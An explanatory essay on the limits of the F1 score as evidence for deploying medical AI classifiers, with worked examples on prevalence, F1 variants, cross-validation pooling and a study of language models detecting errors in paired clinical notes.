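# Why a High F1 Score Does Not Justify Clinical Deployment

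## The inference from a test score to use on patients

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, picks out the members of one category. It is the harmonic mean of two simpler measures, precision and recall. Machine-learning researchers have long used it outside medicine, and over the past decade it has spread into medical journals, where papers often report a high F1 for an AI model and then recommend the model for use on patients. Sometimes a paper makes no recommendation, but a reader infers one from the score. In both cases, the test score alone does not support the decision about care. A model with a high F1 may well be safe and useful, but showing that takes other evidence.

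Using F1 to justify clinical use is fairly new. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for "F score" or "F1-score" and found fewer than 100 records for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. Much of that rise reflects the arrival of machine learning in medicine, and the count doesn't show how many papers recommended clinical use. They do cite two teams that did. One used F1 to choose among several models of breast cancer spread and wrote that the chosen model could become a point-of-care analysis that reduces deaths. The other relied on F1 to conclude that it had established a heart disease risk model for patients.

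### What a classifier does with a patient

A medical classification model takes in information about a patient and returns a yes or no on whether the patient has a condition. The information can be an image. *Deep Learning-Based Detection Model for Leukemia Cells in Peripheral Blood Smears* describes a leukaemia cell detector that works on photographs of blood and has an F1 of 0.913. The information can also be data recorded at hospital admission, which *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* uses to predict whether a child will have a short or a long stay. Other models read free text. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) presents a language model that reads clinicians' notes for signs of cognitive decline and has an F1 of 0.93 on one set of notes.

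*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies and found that clinical notes were the most common kind of text and clinical decision support the most common purpose. Some of the classification tasks have more than two categories or allow several labels per note, but researchers can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* reports that language models trained and tested on matched collections of clinical text typically reach an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.95 at finding medical concepts. It adds that these results have helped create an impression of strong and stable performance.

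### The four counts

Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set of patients whose true status they already know, each labeled positive if they have the condition and negative if they don't. They run the model without showing it the labels, then compare its output with the labels. A true positive is a positive patient the model flags, and a false negative is one it doesn't flag. A false positive is a negative patient the model flags, and a true negative is one it doesn't flag. The two-by-two table of these counts is called a confusion matrix, and most of the usual accuracy measures, including F1, are calculated from it.

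A hypothetical classifier makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It screens for a condition and flags 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who do not. Its developers test it on 500 people with the condition and 500 controls without it.

| Test set | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

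A clinic then runs the same classifier on 10,000 of its patients, of whom 100 have the condition. Suppose it is exactly as accurate as before, both on people with the condition and on people without it.

| Clinic | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the condition. It is 50% in the test set and 1% in the clinic. Each of the other basic measures uses only one column or one row of the table.

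Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of positives that the model flags. It is 90% in both the test set (450 out of 500) and the clinic (90 out of 100). Specificity, the share of negatives that the model leaves unflagged, is also 90% in both (450 out of 500 and 8,910 out of 9,900). Sensitivity is calculated only from positives and specificity only from negatives, so changing the number of cases in one group does not affect the measure for the other.

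Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. In the test set, 450 of the 500 flagged patients have the condition, a PPV of 90%. In the clinic, the same model correctly flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition but wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 without it, so PPV falls to 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, rises from 90% to 99.9%, but 99% of the clinic's patients are free of the condition before anyone runs the model.

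Building the clinic's table requires the sensitivity, the specificity and the clinic's prevalence, but published studies often omit the specificity. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori et al., 2026) reviewed 226 studies of software that reads cancer notes, nearly all from before large language models became common. F1 appeared in 60.2% of the studies and specificity in 13.3%. A reader can sometimes calculate the missing specificity. In the test set above, 450 true positives at a PPV of 90% imply 50 false positives, and 50 false positives among 500 negatives give a specificity of 90%. This only works if the paper gives the number of negatives tested.

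A model's error counts depend on the labels, which usually come from human judgement. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, points out that specialists often disagree to a degree that other sciences would not accept. At Massachusetts General Hospital, independent experts reviewed cases counted as a model's false negatives and judged its reasoning clinically appropriate in 44% of them. That is a substantial correction, but a review limited to disagreements between the model and the labels can only move the counts in the model's favour, because nobody rechecks the cases where the two agree and are both wrong.

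The other complication is that a classifier's results depend on its cut-off. Many classifiers estimate a probability for each patient and flag those at or above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the invented classifier would catch some of the 10 patients it missed in the clinic, but it would also wrongly flag some of the 8,910 it had correctly left alone. Each table therefore describes the classifier at only one cut-off. In medicine, the relevant cut-off is the decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which a clinician would act. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold should rest on medical reasons. For a woman with an ovarian tumour, for example, a 10% risk of malignancy is a common threshold for more extensive surgery. Cabitza and colleagues complain that researchers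 often compute their measures at an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5 instead.

### Where the counts come from

The same four counts can come from different kinds of studies. In internal validation, researchers test a model on patients from the population that supplied its training data, often by holding some back. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. A retrospective study uses existing records, while a prospective study runs the model on patients as they arrive. In a trial, clinicians have the model's output for some patients but not others, and researchers compare how the two groups fare.

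These categories overlap, since a model can pass an external validation that is entirely retrospective. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of intensive care models that looked only at such tests, warns that the results do not necessarily imply clinical usability. The hospital-stay model has a rarer kind of evidence. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran it silently on live admissions for the first six months of 2024, and its average F1 of 0.76 was consistent with the earlier test. This suggests that the model's performance holds up on new patients at that hospital, but not whether using its predictions would benefit anyone.

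Most models are never tested on outside data, but authors have recommended them anyway. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards in studies* (2023) covers 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models from a PubMed search for 2018 and 2019. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice, 20 came from studies without any external validation. The review included studies using any accuracy measure, so this habit is not specific to F1.

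Those studies are old by the standards of the field, but more recent reviews do not suggest that testing has improved. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, a review of software for urological cancers, found that 86% of studies relied on internal validation alone. Kayira and colleagues found an external test in only 21 of 226 studies. Only two of the 226 systems had moved beyond the research setting, and no study measured an effect on care.

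### Six premises

Written out as an argument, the inference has one stated premise, that the model scored a high F1 on a test set, and a conclusion, that clinicians can use it on patients. At least six further premises have to hold before the conclusion follows:

1. The score reflects an ability to tell patients with the condition from patients without it.
2. The test set has the same prevalence as the clinic.
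3. The cases and controls in the test set resemble the clinic's patients.
4. The metric weighs errors as they matter to patients.
5. Performance on past records holds for new patients.
6. Acting on the output improves care.

Each needs an examination of its own, and they come up below in this order.

The premises can fail separately. The invented classifier can tell patients apart, and the two tables assume that the clinic's patients resemble those in the test set, so the first and third premises hold. The second fails, which alone lowers the PPV from 90% to 8%. Whether this is a problem for the clinic depends on the fourth. Ten missed patients and 990 false alarms may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a repeat blood test, and terrible if it leads to an operation. According to the paper on the leukaemia detector, whether the detector's errors are acceptable will depend on the intended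 use, the consequences of missed cells and the chosen threshold.

In real studies it can be hard to tell which premise has failed. The note reader at Massachusetts General Hospital had a sensitivity of 91% on a balanced set of notes and 62% on a set with realistic prevalence, and the team calls this a "prevalence shift". Prevalence alone cannot explain the drop, because sensitivity is calculated only from the positives and adding negatives does not change it, as the two tables above show. The positive notes in the second set may have been subtler, in which case the third premise failed. Or the model's instructions may have fitted the first set too closely, since an automated loop had revised them on a refinement set until performance reached a target, and scores on material used for tuning tend to be too high.

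An obvious objection is that nobody serious takes a high F1 score as more than a sign that a model is worth further study. That weaker inference is reasonable and needs little more than the first premise. The leukaemia paper draws roughly that conclusion when it proposes studying its detector as an aid to expert review after external validation. The problem is using the same score to justify daily use.

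A different accuracy measure would not justify the stronger claim either. Van Calster and colleagues say that no statistical measure of performance, including those they recommend, can determine whether a model should go into practice. The first, second and fourth premises bear on F1 in particular because of how its formula treats the four counts, but the third, fifth and sixth would be just as necessary for a model with an excellent score on any other measure. The sixth is the easiest to overlook because it can fail when all the others hold. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep predicting well after deployment and still leave patients worse off.

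## How F1 is computed and what it leaves out

To be useful in a clinic, a classifier must be able to tell patients with the condition from patients without it. A high F1 score often shows that it can, but this depends on the make-up of the test set and on which of several F1 calculations the researchers ran. Readers tend to take a high score as proof, though they can't check either of these from the score alone.

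### The formula

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Writing PPV and sensitivity out as counts gives an equivalent form, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The invented classifier had a PPV and a sensitivity of 0.90 on its test set, so the first form gives 2 × 0.90 × 0.90 / 1.80 = 0.90. The second form gives 900 / (900 + 50 + 50) = 0.90. The two can differ only when there are no true positives. The first form is then undefined because it divides zero by zero, while the second gives 0 as long as the model has made at least one error.

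F1 is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of two numbers than an ordinary average does, so a high sensitivity can't make up for a very low PPV, or the other way round. In the clinic, the same classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of about 8%. The ordinary average of those is 0.49, but F1 is 180 / (180 + 990 + 10), or 0.15.

A more general version, Fβ, lets the user give one of the two measures more weight:

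Fβ = (1 + β²) × PPV × sensitivity / (β² × PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is the Fβ score with β = 1. A β above 1 favours sensitivity, and a β below 1 favours PPV. When the formula is written in counts, β = 2 makes each missed patient add four times as much to the denominator as each false alarm. The clinic's F2 is 0.30 and its F0.5 is 0.10, so the score depends considerably on β. In medicine, the choice of β should depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

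### From document search to patients

The formula comes from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents, where the positives are the documents relevant to a search. Van Rijsbergen set out the theory in the chapter *Evaluation* of a 1979 textbook. Researchers in the field already measured PPV and sensitivity, which they called precision and recall, but they disliked comparing systems on two numbers at once. They had invented single scores to replace the pair, but van Rijsbergen complained that many of these were ad hoc.

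Van Rijsbergen based his own score on the assumption that the person searching will give up one unit of PPV for one more unit of sensitivity, but won't give up a second unit of PPV for a second unit of sensitivity. The harmonic mean fits this assumption. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) point out that other averages also fit it, including the geometric mean (the square root of PPV times sensitivity), and conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary.

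F1 got its name and its popularity from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions for programs that read text. At the fourth, in 1992, the programs read reports of terrorist incidents and filled in forms with details such as the target and the perpetrator. Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* explains that the organisers adopted van Rijsbergen's measure because they wanted a program with 50% on both precision and recall to rank above one with 20% on one and 80% on the other. The two programs have the same ordinary average, but their F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.32. The name seems to have been an accident, as Christen and colleagues pass on a recollection that someone at the conference mistook a different function in van Rijsbergen's book, also labelled F, for the measure.

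From there the score spread to machine learning and then to medicine, often without anyone asking whether it suited the new uses. Christen and colleagues found many papers that gave no reason for using it, or used it because earlier papers had. One of their examples is a 2016 review of deep learning on pathology images.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which makes sense for document search. A true negative there is an irrelevant document that the system didn't return, and adding a million more that no sensible system would return shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the search engine. In a clinic, a true negative is a healthy person whom the model didn't flag. Christen and colleagues use the example of cancer, where being correctly told that they don't have it matters a great deal to people.

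*Evaluation* quotes conditions from a rival approach of the time. In 1967 Swets, who had a background in signal detection, wrote that a good measure of search should reflect only the ability to separate wanted items from unwanted ones, and should not depend on "the relative willingness of the system to emit items". Researchers in information retrieval never widely adopted Swets's own measure. F1 doesn't meet the second condition, which causes most of the trouble with using it as evidence of a model's ability.

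### The missing count

If a test set has 500 positives, and a model finds 450 of them and raises 50 false alarms, its F1 is 0.90 regardless of how many negatives the test set has.

| Negatives in the test set | False positives | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 0.90 |

The model in the last row flagged every person without the condition, yet it has the same F1 as a model that almost never flags such people.

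F1 reflects true negatives indirectly when models are compared on the same test set, because each extra false positive means one fewer true negative and lowers F1. But Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that this reasoning needs the total number of cases, which the formula doesn't contain. A reader who sees an F1 of 0.90 in an abstract, without the number of negatives, can't tell which row of the table it came from.

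Even on one test set, very different errors can produce the same F1 score. Christen and colleagues give three sets of results on 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. The counts are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found, of 300 | 250 | 195 | 280 |
| False positives, of 700 negatives | 100 | 12 | 148 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| F1 with the labels swapped | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

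Model B misses 105 patients and Model C misses 20, but F1 does not distinguish between them. If the condition is a treatable cancer, few people would consider the two models equally good.

F1 also depends on which group is labelled positive, as the last row of the table shows. The three models tie when the positive group is people with the condition, but they would not tie if it were people without it, even with the same output for every person. In the invented clinic, swapping the labels raises F1 from 0.15 to 0.95. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) lists this asymmetry among the properties to check before choosing a measure, but does not treat it as a fault in itself, since some problems really are asymmetric.

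The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two classifiers that check the output of language models for safety violations. The test set had 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. The first classifier caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second has the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call the first the correct choice because they want to compare violation rates between language models. Someone who had to investigate every alarm by hand might well prefer the second.

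Christen and colleagues make a more technical objection, that F1's weighting of sensitivity and PPV changes with the model's results. F1 can be written as an ordinary weighted average of the two, in which the weight on sensitivity equals PPV / (PPV + sensitivity). For the same classifier, that weight is one half on the invented test set and about 8% in the clinic. They argue that the relative importance of the two measures should depend on the problem, not on the results of the model being tested. This objection matters only if F1 is read as a weighted average, but many people do read it as a balance between the two.

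### The score for flagging everyone

A model that flags every patient, regardless of their data, has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV equal to the prevalence, π. Its F1 is therefore 2π / (1 + π).

| Prevalence in the test set | F1 for flagging everyone |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Flagging everyone also gives the highest F1 that random guessing can reach. A model that flags people at random has a PPV equal to the prevalence no matter how many it flags, so flagging more people raises sensitivity without lowering PPV, and F1 rises until the model flags everyone.

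So an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set is no evidence of ability, while the clinic's 0.15 looks poor but is well above the 0.02 that guessing would get there. Powers found this problem in programs that label words by part of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so programs that always called it a noun got an F1 of about 0.95 on it. According to Powers, researchers were raising their scores by replacing real analysis with guesses like this.

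The same arithmetic shows that a high score can be informative when the test set is balanced. If half the cases are positive, a model can reach an F1 of 0.90 only with a sensitivity of at least 82% and a specificity of at least 78%, which indiscriminate flagging cannot achieve. The invented classifier's 0.90 on 500 cases and 500 controls is therefore evidence that it can tell those two groups apart. On a test set with 90% positives, 0.90 would be lower than the score from flagging everyone. Hospital data can easily look like that when researchers start from patients whom a specialist has already referred.

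### Four scores with one name

Software can report several versions of F1, and papers don't always specify which one they report. The versions differ in how they handle the two classes, patients with the condition and patients without it.

Binary F1 is the score described so far, for the positive class alone. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, and weighted F1 is the average with each class weighted by its size. Micro F1 is the formula applied once to the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across both classes. The terms micro and macro also come from information retrieval, where *Evaluation* uses them for pooling and averaging over search requests.

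In the invented clinic, F1 is 0.15 for the 100 patients with the condition and 0.95 for the 9,900 without it. The macro score is the simple average of the two, 0.55. The weighted score weights each class by its share of patients, 1% and 99%, which gives 0.94. The micro score counts every mistake once as a false positive for one class and once as a false negative for the other, so it equals the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 0.90. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) note in *Beyond Point Estimates* that micro F1 always equals accuracy when each case has a single label.

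| Version of F1 in the clinic | Invented classifier | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Macro | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Micro | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Weighted | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A paper could truthfully report any number in the first column as "the F1 score" of this classifier. The micro and weighted scores are high because 99% of the clinic's patients don't have the condition. A model that flags nobody, and so misses all 100 patients who do have it, scores higher on both.

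Macro F1 weights both classes equally, however small one is, and unlike binary F1 it doesn't change when the labels are swapped. Collot and colleagues point out that it still varies with prevalence, because the F1 for each class does. The names aren't reliable either. Collot and colleagues call the binary score a "micro average", but on the clinic's figures the usual micro average is 0.90 and the binary score is 0.15. A reader who finds a high F1 for a rare condition should check the sensitivity and PPV on the positive class before trusting it.

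### Folds and small samples

Medical data sets are often too small for researchers to set aside a large part for testing, so many use cross-validation. They divide the data into equal parts, called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. This produces several confusion matrices, which the researchers must combine into one score.

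Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found three ways of computing F1 across cross-validation folds in the literature. They looked informally through dozens of articles and found no mention of the method in most of them. They then worked through a real example, a text classifier with four folds and 15 positives among 1,504 documents.

| Fold | Positives | Found | False positives | F1 |
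|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |

The same run of the same model has three different F1 scores, depending on how the results from the folds are combined. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging PPV and sensitivity over the folds and then taking their harmonic mean gives 73%. Adding up the counts (14 found, 19 false positives, one missed) and applying the formula once gives 58%.

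A simulation compared these methods using a classifier with a preset true F1, repeating a ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times. Only pooling the counts across folds gave almost no bias. The other methods are biased because F1 is not a simple proportion. How much one more missed patient lowers F1 depends on the other results in the fold, and the drop can be large in a fold with four positives. The errors were largest when positives were rare.

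The differences between ways of combining F1 across folds were larger still when the model flagged nobody in one fold, because that fold's PPV is undefined. Some software then records an F1 of zero for the fold, and some skips it. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, pooling the folds gave an F1 of 77%, recording a zero gave 67% or 68%, and skipping the fold gave 89% or 91%. Someone could report 91% without knowing that the software had left out the model's worst fold.

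Pooling removes the bias but not the uncertainty that comes from having few patients. Suppose a test set has 50 positives and the model finds 45. Its measured sensitivity is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. If the test set also has 50 negatives and the model raises five false alarms, F1 is also 0.90, and the uncertainty about sensitivity alone means it could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.93. Finding 450 out of 500 positives would narrow the interval for sensitivity to between 0.87 and 0.92. Adding ten thousand healthy people to the test set would not narrow it, because sensitivity is measured only on positives.

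According to Hong and colleagues, researchers often report F1 and similar measures without a confidence interval. When they do include one, the usual method assumes that every observation is independent, which is false if the test set contains several scans or notes from each patient. Hong and colleagues simulated such data with 100 to 300 strongly related observations per patient. In the worst arrangement, intervals for macro F1 that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 36% to 44% of the time. A method that accounted for the grouping by patient came close to 95%.

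They also calculated how much data a study needs to show that a model's F1 is above the required 0.80. Their simulated model had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85%, for a true F1 of about 0.82. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model met the standard, a study needed 7,100 observations, 100 from each of 71 patients. A model with a true F1 further above 0.80 would need less data.

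### Clinical notes in pairs

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, August 2026) shows that some language models come close to flagging everyone and still have respectable F1 scores.

Zhang and Beheshti tested whether 15 open language models could tell if a clinical note contained a medical error. A hospital can download open models and run them on its own computers, and five of the 15 were built for medicine. The notes came in pairs, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one sentence changed to introduce an error. For example, the copy might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. There were four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese, with between 100 and 286 pairs each. The models read each note separately, without seeing the other note in the pair. Each model ran on each test set under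 four set-ups, using a neutral or a cautious instruction, with or without randomness in its answers, for a total of 240 runs.

The results look moderate by the usual measures, with F1 as high as 0.80. But in 178 of the runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, was no higher than 0.6. Zhang and Beheshti also calculated the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which the model flagged the flawed note and cleared the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs, which is the chance level for the three sets with equal numbers of flawed and correct notes. The chance level is about 23% for the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes have an error. Across all four sets, 13 of the 15 models had an average rate below 25%.

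| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

The first two rows show the only models above 25%. The last row shows the worst of the 15 models, which flagged almost everything.

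A model can have a decent F1 without getting both notes right in any pair. If it answers "error" every time, its sensitivity is 1 and, on a balanced set, its PPV is one half, so its F1 is 2 × ½ × 1 / (½ + 1) = 2/3. It gets no pair right because it also flags the correct note in each one. More generally, the rate at which a model gets both notes right can't exceed its sensitivity or its specificity, whichever is lower. F1 doesn't have this limit because its formula doesn't include specificity.

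On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, all under 6%. In one of the four set-ups, the top F1 on this set was 0.680, from a model that flagged 97% of the notes. Flagging every note would have scored 0.685. On the Japanese set, flagging every note would score 0.78, just below the highest F1 in the study. Across all models and sets, the share of notes a model flagged correlated strongly with its F1 (0.85) and negatively with its both-correct rate (−0.49), so a hospital that picked its model by F1 would often have picked one of the worst by both-correct rate.

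"Below chance" slightly overstates how badly these models did. A coin flip for each note gets both notes right in a quarter of pairs and both wrong in another quarter. A language model tends to give the same answer to two notes that differ by one sentence, which lowers both rates. The first rate minus the second equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Llama 3.1-70B got both notes right in about 20% of pairs and both wrong in about 5%, a gap of 15 points. It therefore had a little ability to spot errors, and the same is probably true of several other models under the 25% line. Gemma 3-4B, with a gap of between one and two points, had essentially none.

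The models' explanations were no better a guide than their F1. Each model had to quote the text it based its answer on. In the largest English set, among the pairs where a model flagged both the flawed note and the correct one, it quoted the altered sentence in the flawed note 69% of the time on average, against about 13% for picking a sentence at random. A doctor who checked only the flawed notes in these pairs would usually see a correct verdict and correct evidence. Results also varied with the wording of the instruction and the randomness setting. On one English set, the share of pairs in which Llama 3.1-70B judged both notes correctly ranged from 9% to 45% over the four set-ups.

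Zhang and Beheshti's study provides little evidence about what the best current systems can do. The open models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by 2026 standards, and the two largest date from 2024. They were given no worked examples and no training on the task, either of which might have helped. All the errors were altered sentences, with nothing added or left out. Zhang and Beheshti also ran one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the largest English set, and it got 42.3% of pairs right, far more than any of the open models. The study provides more evidence about F1, because GPT-5 mini's F1 was 0.66, lower than the score for flagging every note.

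Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the problem shrinks as models improve. At a balanced accuracy of around 90%, a model's habit of flagging can inflate F1 only slightly. On a balanced set of pairs, an F1 of 0.90 guarantees that the model got at least 78% of the pairs right. The main concern is F1 scores between about 0.6 and 0.8, which papers often describe as moderate or promising.

### Where F1 is a reasonable choice

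F1 can still be a reasonable measure for some purposes. Powers, perhaps its harshest critic, grants that it is "not unreasonable" for someone who cares about only one class. Christen and colleagues say researchers should consider it only if they have clear evidence that misclassifying one of the classes doesn't matter to the problem.

The blog post *f measure versus accuracy* (2007) suggests choosing between F1 and accuracy based on whether "not X" is a meaningful category. Accuracy makes sense for telling Coke from Pepsi, since both are real categories. F1 becomes much more attractive for telling Coke from anything else, even if Coke isn't rare. The post's main example is finding people's names in text, where true negatives can't be counted because there is no sensible way to list all the stretches of words that aren't names.

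A program that picks out drug names or symptoms from a doctor's note has no countable set of negatives, so F1, which ignores true negatives, is a natural way to score it. The F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95 that language models reach at finding medical concepts in text come from tasks like this. But when the task is to decide whether a patient has a disease, the clinic can count the patients without it, and a false alarm has consequences for them.

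F1 also has an advantage over accuracy when the condition is rare. In the invented clinic, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate but has a binary F1 of zero, which better reflects its failure to find any cases. This is a common and fair reason for choosing F1, although balanced accuracy would give the same model only 0.5, the score for guessing. F1 does account for false alarms when several versions of a model are compared on the same patients, since the number of negatives is fixed.

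Christen and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses F1 always report PPV and sensitivity with it. If a paper also gives the numbers of positives and negatives in the test set, readers can calculate the F1 score that flagging everyone would get, as well as any other version of F1.

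## How the share of patients with the condition changes F1

The invented classifier's F1 fell from 0.90 on its test set to 0.15 in the clinic only because prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. A high F1 therefore carries over to a clinic only if prevalence there is about the same as in the test set, and in medicine the two often differ. The change in F1 is easy to calculate in advance.

### A formula with prevalence in it

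Suppose a model runs on N patients. Call the prevalence π, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Then πN patients have the condition, and the model flags a share Se of them. The other (1 − π)N patients don't have it, and the model wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. This gives the three counts that F1 needs:

TP = πN × Se

FN = πN × (1 − Se)

FP = (1 − π)N × (1 − Sp)

Putting them into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) makes N cancel:

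F1 = 2π·Se / (2π·Se + π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

The two terms with Se in the denominator add up to π(1 + Se), so

F1 = 2π·Se / (π(1 + Se) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp))

The same counts give PPV = π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)). Li (2024) rewrites many accuracy measures in this way in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*.

For the invented classifier at a prevalence of 10%, F1 is 0.18 / (0.19 + 0.09), or 0.64. Other prevalences work the same way.

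| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

False alarms only double from the top row to the bottom, while correct flags fall by a factor of 500. When a condition is very rare, F1 is roughly proportional to prevalence, so halving prevalence nearly halves F1.

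As prevalence drops, F1 falls slowly at first and then steeply. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, defines the prevalence threshold as the point where the curve of PPV against prevalence bends most sharply. It equals √(1 − Sp) / (√Se + √(1 − Sp)), which is 25% for the invented classifier. Between 100% and 25% prevalence, that classifier's F1 drops only from 0.95 to 0.82. Balayla shows that for any classifier, F1 at full prevalence is at most 1.5 times F1 at the threshold, and that below the threshold the ratio has no upper limit. The threshold has no clinical meaning of its own, since a PPV of 75% may be too low for one decision and more than enough for another. But it explains why a moderate difference in prevalence between the test set and the clinic changes F1 little when the condition is fairly common in both, while F1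 from a balanced test set can be very misleading when the condition is rare in the clinic.

### What a clinic would see

At 1% prevalence, 11 of every 12 flagged patients don't have the condition. A clinician who had read "F1 0.90, PPV 90%" in the paper would expect only one in ten flagged patients not to have it. To keep the PPV at 90% in this clinic, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 people without the condition, which requires a specificity of 99.9%.

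The flag still raises a patient's chance of having the condition from 1% to about 8%. Whether that is useful depends on what happens to flagged patients next. *A model for predicting celiac disease among undiagnosed subjects* (Alam, Hjort and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built from a Norwegian population survey, that picks out adults for a blood test for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. About 1% of the people studied had the disease without knowing it. At one cut-off, the model flagged 6,194 of the 15,594 people in the test set and found 126 of the 146 cases. The PPV was 2%, and the counts give an F1 of 0.04.

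The model's F1 is only 0.04, but it might still be useful. Testing everyone would take about 107 blood tests per case found, while testing only the people the model flags would take about 49 but miss 20 cases. If the same model kept its sensitivity (86%) and specificity (61%) on a balanced test set, where half the patients have the condition, the formula would give an F1 of 0.77.

### Why test sets contain so many positives

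The main reason researchers test models on known cases and controls is cost. To measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points, they need around 500 patients with the condition. At a prevalence of 1%, they would have to examine some 50,000 people and obtain a reliable diagnosis for each. The Norwegian survey did something similar, taking blood samples from 56,042 adults and biopsies from those who tested positive, and found 465 new cases. Few teams can do that for every model. Collecting 500 known cases and 500 controls is much cheaper and measures sensitivity just as precisely.

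Hospital records can unintentionally contain a high share of positive cases because doctors have already selected the patients. Benchmarks are often balanced on purpose, so that guessing scores 50% and results are easy to compare. The paired clinical notes in Zhang and Beheshti's study are nearly balanced by design.

Researchers can reasonably estimate sensitivity and specificity from an enriched test set. But when the paper also reports PPV and F1, readers may wrongly expect the same values in their own patients.

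### Recomputing the numbers for a particular clinic

A reader who has the sensitivity and specificity needs only one more number, the prevalence among the patients on whom the clinic would run the model. This may differ from the prevalence in the general population. For a model that reads scans, it is the share of scanned patients who have the condition.

PPV can be calculated mentally using odds. Multiplying the odds of having the condition by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by 1 − Sp, gives the odds for a flagged patient. The invented classifier's ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. At 1% prevalence the odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so one in 12 flagged patients has the condition.

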